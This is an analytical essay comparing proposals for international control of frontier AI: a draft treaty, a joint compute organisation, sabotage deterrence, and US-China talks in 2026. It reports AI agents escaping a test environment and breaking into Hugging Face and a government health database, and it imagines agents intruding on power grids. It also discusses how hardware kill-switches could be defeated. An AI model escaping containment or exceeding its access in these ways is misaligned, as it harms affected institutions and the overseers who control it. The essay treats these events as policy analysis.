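| **Council** | Five permanent UN Security Council members and ten elected states | The United States and China, with room for others |
| **Inspecting a suspected site** | A majority of the council | Both powers must agree |
| **Approving a medium-sized training run** | Silence for 30 days counts as approval | Inspectors from both powers must approve in writing, on site |
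| **Information about declared runs** | Stays inside the agency unless there is a violation | Goes to both powers |
| **Amending the treaty** | Any member can block | The council decides alone |

The paper seems to be later than the web draft, because one of its notes still uses the draft's name for the agency. If so, the drafters replaced a supranational council with one that is intergovernmental for the United States and China and supranational for everyone else. France or India would need American and Chinese permission for a medium-sized training run on its own soil, but could not vote on whether to inspect an American or Chinese site. The paper argues that this arrangement reflects where power over AI lies and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

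The paper is probably right that neither country would accept the web draft. A council without vetoes could order an inspection of an American military base on the votes of eight other governments. But the paper's solution restores the weakness that stopped the Security Council from acting against its permanent members.

In both versions, a Director-General would run the technical staff for a four-year term and could change the limits on training, chip clusters and research without waiting for the council if delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If a researcher discovered a method that cut the computation needed for training by a factor of ten, the Director-General could lower the threshold for the ban from 10²⁴ to 10²³ that afternoon, without calling a conference or renegotiating the treaty.

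A majority could then make the lower limit permanent under the web draft, but under the paper the United States or China could let it lapse by withholding consent. A government that wanted to use the new method could wait until day 31 and start a run of 10²⁴ calculations, which the paper estimates would take 1,000 chips about 12 days. It might not have to wait, because the paper also gives each power a veto over the technical staff's decisions and does not clearly exempt emergency changes.

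### Outsiders, leavers and violators

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to states outside the treaty. The paper suggests that members could also stop those states from renting chips abroad or using AI models over the internet. Joining would bring a commercial reward, since only members could legally run large groups of chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign, because China claims it as its own territory. The paper proposes that Taiwan promise to follow the treaty from outside, as it already does with nuclear inspection.

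Leaving the agreement would be harder than leaving the INF Treaty was. A state would have to give 12 months' notice, twice what the INF Treaty required, and during that time hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making machines or make them permanently unusable. This would remove most of the danger if the state complied. But a government that had decided to race for advanced AI would have a strong reason to keep its chips, and the paper concedes that penalties did not stop North Korea from leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and building a bomb.

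The paper therefore mentions stronger measures, though it leaves them out of its rules on withdrawal. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres, or make chips that stop working unless several governments regularly renew their licences. A switch works only if its signal reaches the chip, so a government could defeat it by disconnecting the data centre. Licences would expire without a signal. If they lasted a month, a state that broke away could use its chips for at most another month, unless its engineers found a way round the lock. But any government whose approval was required could also threaten the others' economies by refusing to renew the licences.

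The council could demand closer monitoring of a violator, order it to give up chips, or call for sanctions. In ordinary cases, governments would start with diplomacy, trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. If these failed, any member could take what the treaty calls "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. In an emergency, a member could skip the milder steps. The same rules apply to states that never joined.

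The agency would have no soldiers, so a member that decided to act would use its own. That member would have to publish its reasons, minimise harm to civilians, and stop once the danger was over. The other members, including the target, would promise not to retaliate. That promise is the least believable in the treaty, because a nuclear power would have to treat a rival's bombing of its data centres as legitimate, and no third party could make it comply.

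The legal basis for such strikes is also doubtful. The treaty relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Members could agree to accept strikes on themselves, but they could not consent on behalf of a state outside the treaty.

### A joint organisation for compute

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would continue AI development under joint control. Its organisation would take over existing large training centres and gradually move most frontier chips into one or a few guarded sites. Research that used more than a set amount of computation would be legal only there. As training became more efficient, the organisation would lower that amount, so its monopoly would grow.

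Member states would use the organisation's AI models on its chips for approved purposes, and would share any technology the models invented. Quotas would divide the computing time partly by population. That would appeal to India more than to the United States, which has far more computing power per person than most countries and would give up much of its lead.

The plan models its decision-making on the European Coal and Steel Community. Member governments would appoint the leaders of a strong executive for fixed terms. The executive would act quickly on its own authority, but a parliament could dismiss it. The plan also cites the Community's speed as an encouraging precedent, since only 27 months passed between Schuman's proposal in May 1950 and the start of the High Authority's work. But an organisation that held the chips itself would go further than the Community did, and would be closer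 to the atomic authority that governments rejected in 1946.

The organisation could cut off a violator's access to its best models, then to all its advanced models, and finally to computing power, with a larger vote needed for each step. Member states would have their own enforcement powers. A minority of them, perhaps 30%, could switch off chips remotely. As a last resort, any state with the means could bomb a site. The organisation would have built the sites far from cities so that bombing them would kill few people.

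The 30% rule is the most original part of the plan because, unlike a veto, it would let a minority take action rather than block it, even if most members wanted to protect the violator. Suppose 20 members decide independently, each with a 50% chance of voting to act against a real violation and a 10% chance of voting to act on a false alarm.

| Votes needed | Chance of acting on a real violation | Chance of acting on a false alarm |
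|---|---|---|
| **6 of 20** | 98% | 1% |
| **11 of 20** | 41% | Almost zero |

With these figures, the lower threshold more than doubles the probability of action, the *q* of the earlier calculation, with little downside. But governments vote with their allies. If seven of the 20 members were American allies, they could switch off Chinese data centres without persuading anyone else. China would want a bloc of the same size before it joined, and then each side could shut down the other's data centres. The plan allows a higher threshold, even above half, which would reduce this danger but give up most of the advantage.

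Gathering the chips in a few places also has a drawback, because a host government that seized one site would gain a large share of them. If the organisation split the chips equally among *n* sites, the host would hold 1/*n* of them. With two sites, it would have as much computing power as the rest of the world, and with ten it would have a ninth as much. The consultants who designed the atomic authority wanted to spread its plants across many countries for this reason, whereas an AI inspectorate would prefer few sites because they are easier to watch. Explosives or switches installed beforehand could make a seized site useless, if the host had not disabled them first.

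Under the plan, European governments would start the organisation and then bring in the United States and China. France and Britain, which have nuclear weapons, would warn that they might respond with increasing force, in the extreme case missiles, if another state approached human-level AI outside any cooperative framework. The warning might persuade the United States that the danger was serious, but it might equally lead it to protect its data centres and develop AI faster. The plan's author is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

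### Sabotage and trade as alternatives

A third proposal would do without a common body. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that great powers will treat a rival's attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their survival. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they argue that countries will therefore stop one another by force, with cyberattacks on data centres or even strikes on the chips and power supplies that training needs. A government that expects this has less reason to race. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

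Sabotage requires no treaty, and no accused state can veto it. It also attacks the project itself, so it can cancel at least part of the gain from cheating rather than only adding a penalty. The effect may be temporary, because the target can build another data centre and hide it better. A country could also prepare by scattering its chips or putting them underground.

Sabotage is most dangerous when the intelligence behind it is wrong. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is really making a bid for superintelligence. Intelligence agencies notice 90% of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

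(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.49

so about half of all attacks would hit a country that was keeping to its limits. If inspectors cut the false alarms to 1% without missing more real bids, the figure would rise to about 83%. An inspectorate would therefore make even a policy of sabotage much safer. It would also give an innocent government a way to prove its innocence before the attack.

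Under the trade barriers that Trager and others propose, an international agency would certify each country's AI regulation. Certified countries would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries and would stop selling those countries chips. Each government could enforce this at its own border, without a world police force or the risk of a mistaken bombing, and companies that wanted access to foreign markets would press their own governments to comply. This could work well for safety rules in most countries, and it might be the best way to bring in the many states that do not build frontier models. It would do much less to stop a government that expected a decisive advantage within a year, because the harm from lost exports would build gradually and a state that came to dominate the world economy could make up for it afterwards.

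### A secret cluster at a military base

The designs are easiest to compare using one hypothetical case. State A, one of the two leading AI powers, has secretly put 10,000 H100-class chips in a military base. Its rival, state B, learns of them from a defector. Both states have joined the authority, whichever design it follows.

By the MIRI paper's estimate, A's cluster could reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ calculations in 1.2 days. The earlier figure of about three days assumed slower arithmetic. Reaching the limit would not necessarily give A superintelligence. If a decisive system took 10²⁷ calculations, the cluster would need more than three years, or 12 days if A's researchers had also found a method a hundred times more efficient. B would not know how many calculations a decisive system took or whether A had found such a method.

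| | Treaty with two-power council | Treaty with 15-member council | Compute organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides on a response** | A and B together, or B alone in an emergency | A majority, or any member in an emergency | The organisation, or about 30% of members |
| **Who acts** | B | Any willing members | The organisation, then willing members |
| **Fastest peaceful step** | Inspection a day after A agrees | Inspection about two days after the request | Loss of access to models, perhaps within hours |
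| **If A resists** | Sanctions or attack by B | Sanctions or attack by willing members | Remote switches, then attack |

Under the paper's treaty, B would probably ask A to explain itself. A would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to answer it. Suppose A replies that the base runs weather forecasts. B asks for an inspection, and A, as half of the council, refuses. The council cannot find A in breach without A's consent either. B can then give up or take protective action on its own, as it could have without a treaty. If B bombs the base, the council will review the strike, but B can also block any finding against itself.

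The treaty would still have helped B. It makes the undeclared cluster a violation in itself, whereas without it a base full of chips would have been legal and A could have said that it was no concern of B's. A's refusal to open the base is also evidence that other governments can see, so B might find it easier to recruit them for sanctions. But in this version the treaty gives B a better justification for sabotage without creating a common enforcer.

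The web draft does better at first. B can ask for an inspection directly, the council can vote after a day, and A then has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, B's officials may watch the site and search vehicles as they leave. A cannot block the vote, but it can reject individual inspectors because both A and B must approve the team. If A refuses to let inspectors in, a council majority can declare a violation and recommend force.

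Someone would then have to attack a nuclear power. A majority vote would not make that safer, and elected members might be more willing to vote for a strike than to take part in one. The vote would probably matter most for sanctions, because it could make hesitant members take sides publicly.

The compute organisation could hurt A without sending anyone across a border. Most of A's legitimate AI work would run on the organisation's chips, and its staff could cut off A's access much as a company suspends a customer's account. In a country whose banks, hospitals and factories relied on that AI, this would do far more harm than the European Union's fines did to Poland, and it could happen early enough to make a difference.

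It would leave the secret cluster running, however. A government that had planned its breakout would have stored copies of useful models and kept essential services off the organisation's chips. Remote switches might work on the hidden chips if the makers had built them in and A had left the chips connected, but A would be unlikely to use such chips if it could get others, such as older chips or those from its own factories. B and its allies would then be left with the option of attacking the base. But if the organisation controlled most of the world's chips, A would have 10,000 against millions, and the others could pull ahead in defensive technology while they decided what to do.

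That advantage depends on A having agreed beforehand to put most of its chips where others could switch them off. The organisation would be strong against a violator only if the leading powers had already made themselves vulnerable in this way, and each would hesitate to go first. The treaty requires much less of them, and is correspondingly less effective against a leading power that cheats.

### Could the enforcer take over?

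A body able to stop the United States or China might also be able to do much more. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note that Forethought describes as work in progress, explains how a joint AI project could end up ruling the world without anyone planning it. The note concerns the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

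The argument starts with who decides what instructions and values developers build into AGI. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board. If AGI then speeds up AI research enough to produce superintelligence, the board would control that too. The board could then automate almost the whole economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed, and prevent anyone else from catching up. Unless others intervened quickly, the board would decide what happened next, including whether to give any power back.

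Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to gain control of the world, because its own government could monitor it and take it over. A single government would be harder to stop, but other countries could still threaten war or withhold chip-making equipment. A group of governments would be harder still to stop, since it would start with more military power and might include the whole chip supply chain. Joint control therefore reduces the risk that one ruler will take over the project, but increases the risk that the project will dominate the world.

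On that basis, Forethought prefers several governments to one, and a temporary arrangement that the parties must renegotiate after some years. It also favors fixed, weighted votes. If each person had one vote, a state could gain power by multiplying its population, perhaps with digital citizens. If each country had one vote, around 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought argues that the danger of world government makes these features more attractive, but does not claim that they are best overall.

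Its most contentious preference is for a coalition of democracies over one that includes all countries. It argues that including every country would require the United States to give up too much power and might increase the risk of authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join such a coalition.

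A coalition like this could not serve as an arms control body, whatever its merits for building AI, because it would leave out China. Forethought recognises that outsiders might steal the project's models, cut corners on safety or attack it, so it wants the coalition to offer them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. These promises face the same commitment problem that Patell and Guest found in American promises of restraint.

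These worries fully apply to the compute organisation, which would run the world's most advanced AI. The plan would let it use those systems only for a few purposes, such as developing safer AI and building defences, but compliance would depend largely on its own staff. A treaty agency that only halted projects would be much less dangerous, because anyone who captured it would gain inspectors and a register of chips, but no army or frontier models.

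The treaty could still be abused. Under the paper's version, the United States and China can amend it without any other member's consent. They could exempt themselves and go on denying large training runs to every other member, which would turn a safety agreement into a shared monopoly. The web draft protects smaller states from this by letting any of them block an amendment. But it would also let the agency monitor the "whereabouts" of AI researchers, a power that an authoritarian government would want. The paper's version drops that word but still lets the agency monitor their jobs. Its drafters accept that the treaty creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they expect a greater risk from a race that might leave as few as one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

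The compute plan would divide the power to halt among several parties. A minority of states could impose a pause over the organisation's objections, and governments would keep switches and weapons that the organisation did not control. This reasoning is sound for training, because some useful models will arrive late if too many people can stop a training run, but a mistake may be permanent if too few can. It therefore makes sense to require broad agreement to start a risky project and very little to stop it.

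If hospitals, power grids and armed forces already depend on AI running on the organisation's chips, a switch that turns those chips off is a weapon, and letting 30% of members trigger it makes its use more likely. Governments could reduce this danger by limiting easily triggered switches to training clusters and requiring a much larger vote to cut off essential services, but this would also weaken the organisation's main sanction against a violator.

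Divided control also stops working once states can no longer switch off or destroy what the organisation is building. If the organisation developed superintelligence and its leaders chose to use it, they might disable the switches and the missiles before anyone voted. The members' best protection would be to pause development well before that point, even though nobody could yet be sure superintelligence was close.

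## The United States and China in 2026

The draft treaty and the compute organisation could restrain the leading AI powers only if the United States and China joined. In the last months of 2026, the two governments agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. According to the United States, they also agreed to keep humans involved in major military action. They have not agreed to limit the systems they build, and the United States opposes any global body that might set such limits.

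### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France held the UN Security Council's presidency in September and invited ministers to a meeting on the most capable AI systems. The meeting was the Council's first on the danger of losing control of such systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had also got into a government health database.

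Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists specific requests from three of the invited speakers. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how dangerous they are. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow bans that every country could support, such as one on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to verify what they told each other. These steps would help with detection, but none would create a body that could enforce an agreement.

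The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and said the world had to regulate AI as it had the atom, Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected that. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He was willing to share best practices with other governments, but he wanted each to regulate AI for its own people. According to Xinhua, Russia's delegate also wanted states to decide on controls nationally and said any international talks should proceed by consensus, a rule that gives every state a veto.

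### A dialogue and a warning line

Two days later, at the end of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except for the name of the technology. The American statement uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, which is now the Trump administration's term for AI in general, including systems far less capable than those researchers call superintelligent.

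Neither statement defined an incident. American officials had talked beforehand about agents escaping control and about cyberattacks by non-state groups, but the White House did not say which agencies would run the channel or when they would have to use it, Arab48 reported. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. He pointed out that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI system accidentally shutting down a hospital.

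Suppose an American company's agent escapes during a test and breaks into the control system of a Chinese power grid. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and would have to decide quickly whether it was an attack. A call from Washington on the warning line might stop them from retaliating, if they believed it. But a government that had attacked on purpose would also say it was an accident. To convince China, the United States might have to hand over the agent's logs and help remove the agent, which could reveal how the company's systems work. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected such information.

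In Fearon's terms, the channel helps with private information, because a government can use it to explain what has happened. It does little about the commitment problem, because it does not make promises about future behaviour more believable.

The US and China have made little visible progress on their AI dialogue since September. China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue was held during trade talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and both governments promised another round in November. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November,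 but neither government seems to have announced a separate round that month, or said that the channel was working and what it covered.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on a rule for military AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contained the rule. Xi told Trump that the two countries should make sure AI "remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That is compatible with Bessent's version but much vaguer. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails".

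In November 2024, President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The Shenzhen understanding is less clear and covers far more of what armed forces do, so its wording matters more.

In an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The two wordings differ in ordinary cases such as a minor operation, where only the first would call for human involvement.

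| Case | A human in any military decision AI makes | A human before any major operation begins |
|---|---|---|
| **An officer launches 500 drones, which choose their own targets** | Breach | No breach |
| **A ship's defences automatically shoot down an incoming missile** | Breach | Probably no breach |
| **An AI agent disables a power grid without asking anyone** | Breach | Breach, if the operation counts as major |

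The first version would ban defences that navies have used for decades against missiles that can arrive faster than a person can react. Neither government is likely to have meant that. The second version would permit almost any autonomous weapon as long as a person started the operation.

The word "involved" is also unclear. If software proposes 600 targets an hour and three officers approve them, each officer has 18 seconds per target. A human is then involved in every decision but can hardly check any of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to depend on the machine's advice unless someone defined which decisions belong to people. He said the Chinese military wants AI so it can decide faster than its opponents. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare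 Command, so both armed forces are expanding the kind of system the rule would cover.

### Could anyone enforce it?

A breach would be very hard to detect. A missile looks the same in flight whether an officer or a program chose its target, and an air force could switch from human approval to automatic firing by changing a setting. The best evidence would be in the command system's records, which the accused government would hold. Spies or a defector might reveal a general policy of leaving humans out, but they could rarely show what had happened in a particular attack.

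Suppose a breach has a 2% chance of being detected and the other side then has a 50% chance of acting on it. Then *pq* is 0.01, and by the earlier formula for a common enforcer, the penalty would have to be at least 99 times the violator's gain. The Shenzhen understanding includes no penalty. A government with a complaint could raise it in existing military talks, such as the crisis communication group that met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). It could also take its own officers out of the decision, but that would expose it to the mistakes the rule was meant to prevent.

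The rule may survive anyway because both governments have their own reasons to keep it. Presidents and generals want to control their own weapons, and a machine that starts a war by mistake harms the country that owns it. The gain from cheating is therefore probably small in peacetime. It would grow in a war if one side's automated forces were clearly faster, and each side might then drop the rule for fear that the other already had.

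A global body could help with the wording. Its staff could work through cases like those in the table and get both armed forces to say in advance which decisions need a person, how much time that person must have, and what the system must record. After a disputed attack, it could investigate the way accident investigators do after a plane crash.

Fingerprints, short codes that reveal whether anyone has altered a file, could make the records more trustworthy. Each armed force would send the body a fingerprint of its command logs every hour but keep the logs secret. After an incident, the armed force could release the relevant page, and the fingerprint would show that nobody had rewritten it since. This would help an innocent government prove that an officer had approved an attack before it began. It would not stop a guilty government from withholding the page or filing a false log in the first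 place, and even an accurate log cannot show whether the officer thought about the decision.

To watch targeting decisions as they happened, a global body would need access to the command systems of two nuclear powers in wartime, and anyone who broke into its network would learn their plans. Even with an army large enough to defeat China, the body would not know whether a Chinese officer had approved a particular target. The case for a common enforcer is much stronger for limits on AI training, because inspectors can at least count chips.

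The two governments have not agreed to any such limits. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent told CNBC that the military rule had nothing to do with the competition for better AI, in which "we must stay ahead".

### The sovereignty objection

Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejects global attempts to regulate AI. According to VOA, he has said that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. The day after Trump's UN speech, Kratsios made the constitutional argument to the Security Council, saying that the American people's representatives would make laws for the American people and that other countries should do the same.

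If a supranational body banned a training run that Congress had allowed, American voters could not remove the people who had decided. This loss of democratic control is a real objection, but it is much weaker against a treaty that the Senate has approved and that nobody can change without American consent. The two-power council in the draft treaty would meet the objection in that way, though only for the United States and China.

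The administration also has reasons that have little to do with self-government. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes a policy of getting other countries to adopt American technology and standards, so that American AI becomes the global benchmark. A country that ran its hospitals on American models would keep its legal independence but would depend on American companies and export rules. CSIS also reports that Kratsios called the fear of human extinction from AI an "ideological fixation", and a government that does not believe in that danger has little reason to give up freedom to avoid it.

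The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that has long been sceptical of arms control, argues that AI arms control would favour China. It could do so, for example, if American cheating were easier to detect. Suppose American cheating has an 80% chance of discovery, because employees talk and newspapers publish, and Chinese cheating has a 30% chance. If discovery always led to a response that cancelled the gain from cheating, a further penalty worth a quarter of that gain would deter the United States, but China would need one worth about 2.3 times the gain. A treaty that set the penalty equal to the gain for both countries would restrain only the United States.

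That is a good argument against a treaty with poor inspection, but it is also a reason to want better inspection. It also leaves out what the leading country gains from a limit that both sides keep. Trump says the United States is ahead "by a lot". If he is right, a verified freeze would keep China behind.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argued in a 2023 study of AI and existential risk that a global regulator would be unwise and would probably not work, because many countries would not accept its bans. He preferred agreements on particular harmful uses, with constant contact between governments and developers. The evidence from Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran supports his doubt about compliance. His alternative suits harms such as AI-designed germ weapons, which almost every government wants to prevent. It would do much less to restrain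 a government that expects AI to give it a decisive advantage.

### What China wants and what it would refuse

China's public position sounds like the opposite of the American one. PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry has called for a global governance framework with the UN in the main role and said that no single country or company can solve the problem. At the Security Council in September, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for a greater say for developing countries. Xinhua reported that he also invited states to join the China-promoted World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which he called the first intergovernmental organisation for AI.

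These proposals would favour China without giving anyone much power over it. China's foreign ministry wants the framework to rest on "broad-based consensus", so China could block what it disliked. The UN would give weight to the many countries that want access to AI more than limits on it. As host of the new organisation, China could influence its staff and agenda.

Fu told the Council that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology. He condemned exclusive groups that force others to take sides and serve a few powers' "digital hegemony", according to etnet's *中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026). In a later Council debate in November, he warned against stretching the idea of national security and putting up technological barriers, Elbalad News reported. China would therefore reject an authority that enforced its rules by cutting off chips, the main peaceful penalty anyone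 has proposed, as well as Forethought's coalition of democracies.

China has been cautious on military AI. At UN talks in 2018, it said it favoured banning the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development, and it defined them so narrowly that few real weapons would qualify. At a 2024 meeting in Seoul, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding plan for responsible military AI. China attended but did not endorse it.

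Foreign inspection would probably be even harder for Beijing to accept. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for tighter government control of AI to protect political stability and compete militarily with countries such as the United States, according to Tiền Phong's *Hội đồng Bảo an Liên Hợp Quốc sắp họp về AI*. He also warned that foreign intelligence services could use AI for large-scale spying, and he would see an inspector in a Chinese data centre as part of that threat.

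The two governments are closer on enforcement than their speeches suggest. Trump openly rejects global regulation, while China supports a form of it that could not overrule its own decisions.

### Does an uncontrolled race cost sovereignty too?

The best reply to the sovereignty objection is that a country that refuses a treaty may still lose its freedom to its rivals' AI. Australia had no say in how an American company tested the agent that entered Australia's health database. Altman argued more broadly at the Security Council that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose its view of the world on others.

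States also use their sovereignty when they make treaties. In 1923 an international court rejected Germany's argument that a duty to keep the Kiel Canal open to foreign ships violated its sovereignty, and ruled that the right to make such commitments is part of being sovereign. This answers the general objection that treaties violate sovereignty, but it is less convincing as a defense of a supranational body, which could later impose rules that the state had never accepted.

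Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how the race would end. Suppose a treaty would leave a government with 80% of the freedom it has now, while without a treaty the winner of the race would keep all its freedom and everyone else would lose theirs. The government should prefer the treaty if it thinks its chance of winning is below 80%. The two rivals' chances cannot add up to more than 100%, so at least one has a chance of 50% or less and would be better off with the treaty. If there is also a 10% chance that both lose control of what they build, at least one rival's chance of winning is 45% or less. But if each believes its own chance is 85%, both will refuse the treaty.

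A race might also end without any state gaining a decisive advantage. Suppose the United States thinks that is 70% likely, and gives itself a 60% chance of winning otherwise. Racing then preserves on average 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 88%, of its freedom, more than the treaty's 80%. If it thought a race without a winner was only 30% likely, racing would preserve 72% and the treaty would be better.

The reply is therefore convincing only to those who expect AI to produce a decisive advantage or to escape control. It is strongest for countries such as Australia or Brazil that cannot win the race, although a treaty run by the United States and China might leave them with much less than 80% of their present freedom. It has done little to persuade the American government, which believes it is well ahead and says the warnings are exaggerated. The reply also justifies only as much authority as the danger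 requires. It might persuade a government to accept inspectors and a limit on training, but an enforcer with its own army could threaten a country's freedom as much as a rival would.

### What is politically possible

Specialists on US-China relations expect very little progress soon. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Chan told AFP that he thought an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely" any time soon, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. He thought Trump found it easier to approve talks because he was confident in the American lead. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be near the limit of what the relationship would allow, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

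Both spoke before Bessent announced the rule on military AI. The rule went a little further than the September agreement, but it is unwritten and has no definitions, so it does not contradict what they said.

Others see modest openings. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim was for each side to explain what risks it sees and what it can do about them at home. Melanie Sisson of Brookings thought that even a small agreement could be a foundation for later ones. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency occurs.

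Some American politicians want much more. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Senator Mark Kelly has introduced two bills that aim to keep human judgment in military decisions, Frudd reports. Neither has passed. If Congress adopted them, American law would require officers to follow something like the Shenzhen rule, even if the understanding with China ended. China has no independent legislature or courts that could hold its army to the same rule.
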